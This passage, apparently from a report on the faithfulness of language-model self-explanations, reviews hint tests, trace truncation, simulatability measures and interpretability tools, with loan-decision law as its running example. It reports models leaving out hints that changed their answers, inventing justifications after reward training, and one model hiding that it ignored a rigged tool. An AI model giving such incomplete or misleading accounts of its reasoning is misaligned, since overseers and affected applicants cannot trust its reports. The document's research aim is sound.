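Tests by Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they did not try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model repeatedly wrote about the decision as if some other system had made it. Telling it to predict its own answers barely helped, raising its success rate on house prices from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers did not explain the failures of Llama 3.3 70B, the model they checked for this. When they reworded the income task 50 times, 91%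 of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since the three reasoning models picked the closest of four options at least 98% of the time.

A later study of ordinary text looks more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then made minimal edits to the text to try to reverse their own judgements. The edits succeeded between 3% and 96.5% of the time, depending mainly on the model's size. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model succeeded about 94% of the time on both tasks.

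The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. A film review contains obvious words to swap, such as "dull" for "engaging", but a description of a house doesn't show where a model's threshold is. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, not how far it was from the smallest edit that would have worked. There are too many possible texts to find that edit by checking them all. If a model replaces three negative words, its answer may flip and the text may stay close to the original, even if one replacement would have been enough.

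One of the prompts tested made the explanations more plausible but not reliably more faithful. It told the model to list the words behind its judgement and then change only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons with two other prompts, this produced the edits that best matched the words people had marked as evidence. But these edits did not consistently flip more of the model's answers, and for the larger models they often flipped fewer.

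Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. It is unclear whether size alone will fix the problem, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Anyone with access to the model can easily check this kind of self-explanation by submitting the changed input in a new conversation and seeing whether the answer flips. A lender that used a language model should do this before putting the model's advice in a letter, and could also test whether smaller changes flip the answer.

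### What the law requires a lender to say

US law does not require a counterfactual. A lender must give its principal reasons in an adverse-action notice, but the notice could list income, debt and missed payments without mentioning that lower debt alone would have been enough for approval. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued guidance on how this duty applies to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms. Another circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders could pick reasons from a sample form when those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal.

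The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports that the agency withdrew multiple guidance items on the subject. Lenders must still give their reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the guidance interpreted, but they have less official direction on what counts as an adequate reason when the model is complicated.

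European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since found one, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency had given her only a score that suggested her credit was good and a statement that it gave certain personal data "equal weighting".

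The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

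The CJEU added that a national court could find it sufficient for a company to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the ruling does not specify which differences the company must describe. The lender in the example might comply by giving either of the two true explanations, including the one that would require the applicant to undo her missed payments.

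This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty just by buying scores from someone else.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring.

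It is doubtful whether a lender already owes this explanation. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, so on a simple reading the right exists now. But under the same regulation, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, that would exempt a lender using an existing scoring system. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For now, an applicant in the EU whose refusal was fully automated has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

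## Testing whether written reasons leave out what mattered

A lender can check a proposed counterfactual by submitting it to the model. A reasoning trace is harder to check because every statement in it may be true even if it omits the fact that decided the case, and a closer reading won't reveal the omission. Researchers therefore add an influence to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.

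### The hint test

The researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a language model has approved 200 loan applications. The lender submits the same files again with one line added, saying that the branch manager would refuse this applicant:

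| Second decision | Trace mentions the manager | Trace doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to refusal | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Still approved | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| All | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The model mentioned the manager's opinion in 10 of the 40 refusals, so its score is 25%. In the other 30, it gave reasons such as debt, which had not stopped it from approving the same applicants before. Counting all 200 traces would give 55%, but most of those mentions come from files where the model noted the manager's opinion and approved the loan anyway.

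Some of the 40 switches may also be due to chance, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. If a second run without the manager's line turned 8 approvals into refusals, the line probably caused only about 32 of the 40. The score would then be closer to 10 out of 32, or 31%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes one of the 2023 experiments, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations gave other, plausible reasons.

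In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write long traces, mentioned the hints they had used. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, while others implied wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint it had used in 25% of cases, and R1 in 39%. For the hints that implied wrongdoing, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

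Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions that included a wrong hint and rewarded them for following it. The models learned to follow the hint over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in under 2% of their reasoning traces. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

### Why one model scored both 1% and 95%

Two larger studies followed. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 took part in all four studies, with very different results:

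| Study | Cases counted | R1 mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Switches to the hinted answer | 39% |
| Young | Switches to the hinted answer | 74.8% |
| Mehta | All trials with a wrong hint | 32.3% |
| Cornish and Rogers, wrong hint | All trials with a strong hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, right hint | All trials with a strong hint | 1.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which cases the researchers counted. Mehta's average of 20.7% across models includes trials in which the hint did not change the answer. In one trial, a false tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. This counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the trace did not omit anything that determined the answer.

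Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1 and always hinted at option (A), which was right for 146 of them. The strong version of the hint was a developer's note saying that (A) was correct. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where the note was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right. Only 31 of R1's answers switched from the right option to a wrong (A), and it mentioned the note in 30 of those, so it did very well by the usual way of scoring.

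R1's silence about correct hints is harder to interpret. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so it may not have needed one. Cornish and Rogers reply that a faithful trace would still include the choice to ignore the hint. That seems too strict, since no explanation can list everything that made no difference. Their better evidence is that R1 double-checked its work in 62% of these puzzles without a hint, but in only 45% when the hint confirmed its answer. The hint had changed how R1 worked, but R1 almost never mentioned this in its trace.

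Models also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. In Young's tests, models mentioned a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5% of the cases where it had swayed them, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access in 79.4%. A hint that takes work to use is more likely to appear in the written working. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that, on competition mathematics, Gemini 2 Flash never acknowledged a user's suggestion of the right answer when it was stated plainly, but did so 78% of the time when the model had to work the suggested answer out from an equation.

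Finally, the measured rate depends on how researchers decide whether a trace mentions a hint. Young scored the same 10,276 switches twice. A method that searched for keywords first and sent unclear cases to a panel of language models found mentions in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found them in 69.7%. For R1 alone, the two figures were 94.8% and 74.8%. Young attributes the gap between his result for R1 and the earlier 39% partly to such differences in judging, and also to more explicit hints and possible updates to the model.

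The ranking of models is somewhat more informative than any single percentage. Under the stricter method, the models Young tested ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained almost none of the variation. He could compare a newer model with an older one from the same family in two cases, and the newer model did better in both.

### Telling the model to disclose its influences

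Mehta found that instructing models to check for hints and report any they found raised acknowledgement of hints to 100% in the main experiment and to 85–90% in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. Telling models that their reasoning was being observed made no clear difference.

The instruction caused serious problems. The models appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials where the questions contained none. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing the hint made it more prominent.

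The 68.2% figure may be too high, though. Mehta's software counted a response as an acknowledgement if it contained words such as "hint" or "metadata", and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A response containing "I see no hints" could have been counted as reporting one. The same flaw could have inflated the 100% figure. A prompt asking for full disclosure may therefore not give a lender an accurate list of influences.

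### Cutting and corrupting the trace

The hint test checks whether a known influence appears in the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the trace influences the answer. They cut traces short after each sentence and asked the model to answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably did not affect the answer.

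The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using its written steps.

How much the model relied on its trace depended on the task. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without a trace, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right but 28% of the algebra problems, so a trace was much less necessary for those science questions.

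Two further tests checked for less obvious ways a trace could mislead. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace did not come just from the extra computation. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence that its wording did not contain a hidden code.

On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this trend came from a single family of models and questions whether it holds for others. The measure also makes a model look unfaithful if it can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, even when it writes down exactly the considerations that led to its answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

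The two kinds of test often give different results. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. These traces had influenced the answer without mentioning the hint. The main experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the distinction applies to any model. A refusal letter could describe a calculation that did lead to the refusal without mentioning that the model treated the debt as serious because of the manager's opinion.

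### Contradictions without a planted hint

Ordinary users don't plant hints, so we might learn little about normal use from a low score on these tests. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

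Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. The order of the names affected the answer, but neither trace includes that fact.

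The researchers collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no", and its mistakes in the pair went in that direction. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. These rates are not comparable with Claude's 25% on the hint test, because they cover all pairs, not just those in which something is known to have swayed the model.

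A more innocent explanation is that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which it then reports accurately. This probably accounts for some of the contradictions, but in some pairs the model used the same facts and applied a different standard to them. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly predict the lean towards "yes" or "no" from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

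*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by experimentally changing prompts and, without planting hints, finds many varied cases of unfaithful traces. Some of these traces contain no false reasons but omit important parts of the decision.

### Why traces leave things out

The model may have no access to what caused its answer, as Herrewijnen and her co-authors argue. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could produce a convincing trace. At each step the model could write several reasonable things, and a hint makes those that favour one answer slightly more likely. The final answer then follows from the text, although no sentence mentions the hint. In support of this, Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints affected the answer partly through the trace.

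But lack of access can't fully explain the omissions, since the hint is in the prompt and models often do mention it. In Mehta's study, the model said it had noticed the hint in 99.4% of responses to a follow-up question. Mehta overstates this result by treating it as evidence of deliberate omission. The hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have reread it, and the question was worded in a way that invited a "yes".

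Training may also reward clean, confident final answers. Young searched for keywords in the reasoning traces and in the final answers written for the user. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The gap is consistent with such training, though the experiment did not test the cause. A user who sees only the final answer gets much less information than a researcher who reads the trace.

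Rewards don't explain every omission. The contradictory answers also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 70B with only pre-training, where they were more common than in a related model with post-training (3.25% against 2.09%). In a change to its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to avoid training on the model's reasoning trace. Rewards for the final answer could still affect the trace indirectly.

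Chen and colleagues trained Claude by rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. Mentions became more common at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to write useful steps, but does not specifically encourage it to name what influenced its answer.

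A third explanation is that the model settles on its answer before it writes the reasons. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate as a language model that read the entire trace. Probes applied after the trace were more accurate, so the reasoning may have settled some of the remaining cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models also keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer.

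These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different answers. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave the same one with and without written reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when they favoured an answer only weakly. Reasons written after a model has settled on an answer are therefore not necessarily the least faithful.

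### Objections to the tests

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were contrived. Real exam questions don't come with stolen answers, and the test questions were easy enough for the models to answer without much reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may be unable to use a hint without writing down how. The tests therefore show less about long calculations, but a model could still leave out what mattered when making a decision that takes only a sentence, such as whether to approve a loan.

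The test would also have few switches to count if newer models stopped following the hints. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models still follow them, though wrong hints sway them much less often than right ones. Anthropic, however, concluded that its recent Claude models had largely stopped following hints, and it stopped relying on the test. Recent models from all three families are also more likely to mention a hint when it is wrong, as R1 was on the logic puzzles. Many of these models show only a summary of their trace, so when a hint is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the trace left it out or the summary did.

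Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than false. They generated many traces for each question. For one small model, at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint, a professor's opinion, about 90% of the time. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from having too little room to explain. The 90% figure does not help someone who reads only one trace, because if each trace had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, generating more traces barely helped.

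Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more basic criticism of many faithfulness tests, which assume that the same reasoning produces the same answer and that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. Tests that delete parts of the input also assume that each part contributes independently, but a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

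This criticism is a good reason to distrust any single switch, so in the loan example the lender should run each file several times with and without the manager's line, and also try adding an irrelevant line. The criticism is less damaging to results based on many cases. In Young's study, the hints moved between 20% and 45% of each model's answers to one particular wrong option, which the researcher had picked at random. Random variation would be very unlikely to do that. When the test of contradictory pairs was repeated with many more answers per question, an average of 76% of the pairs still met the criteria.

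The evidence supports treating a trace that doesn't mention a factor as only weak evidence that the factor had no effect, but it doesn't support a general figure for how faithful reasoning traces are. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses a trace to explain a model's behaviour test its faithfulness and report the result. A lender who wants to know whether the manager's opinion affects decisions can remove it and count how many decisions change.

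Traces can still be useful for finding problems. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that developers who monitor a model need enough information to catch the behaviour they are worried about, not a complete account of its reasoning. METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad for difficult tasks. If a loan model's trace gives the manager's opinion as the reason for refusing someone, the lender should investigate, even though many other traces may leave out that influence.

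## Testing whether written reasons predict what the model will do

A hint test searches a written explanation for one influence that the researchers already know about. A broader test checks whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's decisions in other cases. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debt is too high for her income. A reader who believes this would expect the model to approve someone with the same file but half the debt, and to refuse someone who differs only in marital status. The lender can check both predictions by submitting those files to the model.

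Researchers call this property *simulatability*, because the reader tries to simulate the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne and colleagues, builds on two earlier studies to turn simulatability into a measure of how faithful an explanation is.

### Predicting answers to new questions

An observer can often predict a model's answer without learning anything from its explanation. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected for two ways this happens. Sometimes the question makes the answer obvious, so they subtracted the observer's accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it. Sometimes the explanation gives the answer away, as "she is too risky to lend to" would, so they measured the gain separately for explanations that did and didn't do this, and averaged the two results. They estimated that 85% and 97% of the explanations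 in two collections written by people revealed the answer.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked people to predict a model's answers to different questions from its explanation of one answer. If a model writes that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that bacon sandwiches were hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

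Chen and colleagues found that when GPT-4's explanation implied an answer to another yes-or-no question, GPT-4 gave that answer 81% to 84% of the time. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted other answers. The study did not measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

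### How much the explanation adds

The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case that differs slightly from the first.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the second answer. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.
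4. The original model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

Over many pairs of cases, this gives the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

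If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative number means they made predictions worse. The gain depends heavily on the starting accuracy. The same nine-point rise from 85% to 94% gives a gain of 0.60.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Five datasets contain records of real people and cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. A sixth describes invented employees who may be about to leave their jobs. In these six, paired cases differ in at most two features. The seventh consists of computer-generated traffic dilemmas, in which paired cases have the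 same types of people in different numbers. Five models made the predictions.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
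| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were more useful than those of the bigger Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash's were more useful than Gemini 3 Pro's. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. In Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the usefulness of explanations mostly rose during post-training.

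The subject mattered much more. The average gain was 0.43 on diabetes but only 0.06 on the traffic dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −0.30 for Gemma 3 12B. A lender therefore can't rely on a good average score, because the explanations might be misleading on its own task.

It is unclear which kind of written reasons helps most. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user predicted better than reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the opposite with questions about short passages of text. Step-by-step reasoning from a small Llama model improved predictions by 24.0 percentage points, while explanations it wrote after answering improved them by only 3.2. The questions came in pairs about the same passage, so reasoning that repeated facts from the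 passage could also help with the second question.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 6% to 15% of explanations met this definition, with the highest rates among the smallest models. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these errors may have had other causes.

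One of the traffic dilemmas shows that a sensible explanation can fail to predict what a model will do. A self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. With the genders swapped, this principle would have led it to continue again, but it chose to swerve, sacrificing the men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

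Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal like this could be chance. To measure the overall effect of randomness, the researchers collected repeated answers from two models. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' explanations, the gains were only 0.36 and 0.35, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

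In the income task, models judged whether a person earned over $50,000. Highly misleading explanations were roughly one and a half times as common when the two people differed in education as when they did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect on the rate. These results do not support the view, which the dilemma might suggest, that models mostly mislead about gender, race and other sensitive subjects. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

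An explanation that never mentioned race would still predict well if race rarely changed the answer, so this result doesn't mean that models disclose race whenever it matters. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that a white woman who worked as an executive and had never married earned over $50,000. It gave the opposite answer for a divorced Black woman with the same job and education. Its explanation for the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed, the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

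### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it didn't come from the model that made the decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations helped the predictor more, even when the outside model was stronger. But the advantage was small, and the outside explanations kept about 90% of the benefit. The drop in gain ranged from 0.017 for Gemma 3 (from 0.350 to 0.332) to 0.043 for GPT-5 (from 0.359 to 0.317).

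The employee dataset has an example of what the remaining 10% can contain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined the company, while Sonnet stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. For a second woman, who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second woman when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

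Hong and Roth also found that much of the benefit extended to other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge. Access to a hidden reasoning trace can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma models had an advantage without writing one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations did so better than a different model trained to explain them, even when the other model was more capable. But a model could also predict itself well by imagining the new case and answering it, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) does not require it to inspect its own internal states.

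### Can a false explanation predict well?

A false explanation can predict well if the cause it names usually occurs alongside the real one. Suppose the loan model refuses people from certain postcodes, where residents also tend to have high debts, and gives debt as the reason for each refusal. A predictor that relies on this explanation will usually be right. Only pairs of files that differ in postcode or debt, but not both, would expose the error, and these may be rare in real records. Researchers could invent such files, but Mayne and colleagues chose existing cases because invented ones can be unrealistic, such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

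Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a real benefit, and it does make predictions more accurate. But an explanation could have a similar effect without naming the true cause, merely by making the first answer sound well supported.

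A faithful explanation can also fail the test. The complete list of a model's connection strengths describes it perfectly, but nobody could use that list to predict its answers. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had chosen arbitrarily. That may have been true, but checking it would have required asking the same question many times.

The predictor may also ignore a good explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied predictors that guessed how a simpler model would classify texts. On several datasets, predictors matched the model more than 70% of the time after seeing only a task description and the category names, apparently because they were mostly classifying the texts themselves. For one set of medical biographies, an explanation that treated words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against "dentist" scored exactly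 as well as one that treated "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for it. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation prevents this shortcut from being counted as a benefit of the explanation, but the shortcut can still hide a real benefit.

Telling the predictor to imitate the model may not solve this. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses normalized simulatability gain, instructs its predictor not to give its own answer to the question. When Poché and colleagues told their predictors to imitate the model, the scores generally fell.

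Explanations help stronger predictors less. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two best predictors and by 11 to 12 for the other three. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that the benefit was about half as large for a stronger predictor, and that it depended on how they had altered the questions. A gain of 0.30 therefore depends on the predictor and the questions as well as the model's explanations, so a lender cannot directly compare it with a figure from a test that used different predictors or questions.

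The test is still useful despite these problems, but they limit what a good score can support. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) found that different tests for attributions and for selections of important inputs can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because each test checks a different claim about the model. They argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. The same reasoning applies to written explanations. Prediction is a suitable test if an applicant wants to know how the model would treat a slightly different application, but it is weaker evidence if a regulator wants to know whether the model used the applicant's postcode.

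### Why models can pass this test and still hide hints

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Explanations could still usually help predictors. The hint test compares two inputs that differ only in the hint, and it counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. The 7,000 pairs varied ordinary facts such as age and cholesterol, and included many cases where the answer stayed the same. For example, an explanation based on debt and income could predict decisions on ordinary loan files well, yet fail whenever a file includes the branch manager's opinion.

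Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helped a predictor foresee the models' answers to altered questions. The predictor's score rose by about 35 points with hints, but by only about 2 with ordinary variations. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the one for hints balances detected influences against false alarms. The difference is still plausible, because a model can fix the omission of a hint by adding a sentence saying that the hint influenced its answer, whereas predicting its answers to new questions requires a description of how it weighs many facts.

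The training also did not carry over from hints for an answer to hints against one. If a lender trained its model to disclose when the manager's support had influenced it, the lender would still need to test whether the model discloses the influence of the manager's objections.

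## Explanations taken from inside the model

A language model's written reasons can leave out the branch manager's opinion even when that opinion changed the decision. The opinion can only have changed the decision by changing the model's activations, so it must have left some trace in them. Researchers therefore try to explain outputs by reading the activations directly.

Activations have no labels, so someone has to translate them into words, and the translation may be wrong. Even a correct translation may describe something that played no part in the decision. If a loan file includes the applicant's religion, the model's activations will probably represent it somewhere, even if it has no effect on the decision. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

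### Labelled features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary learned in training. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. A feature that is strongest in texts about overdue bills might get the label "late payment". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that labelling can be difficult and that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps.

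An *attribution graph* estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to study a misleading answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends with 91" was already active while Claude read the problem and affected the final answer more than the tool's result did. Claude had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool, but a user would have assumed the tool had produced it.

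### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. A lender could ask an oracle whether its loan model had registered the manager's opinion.

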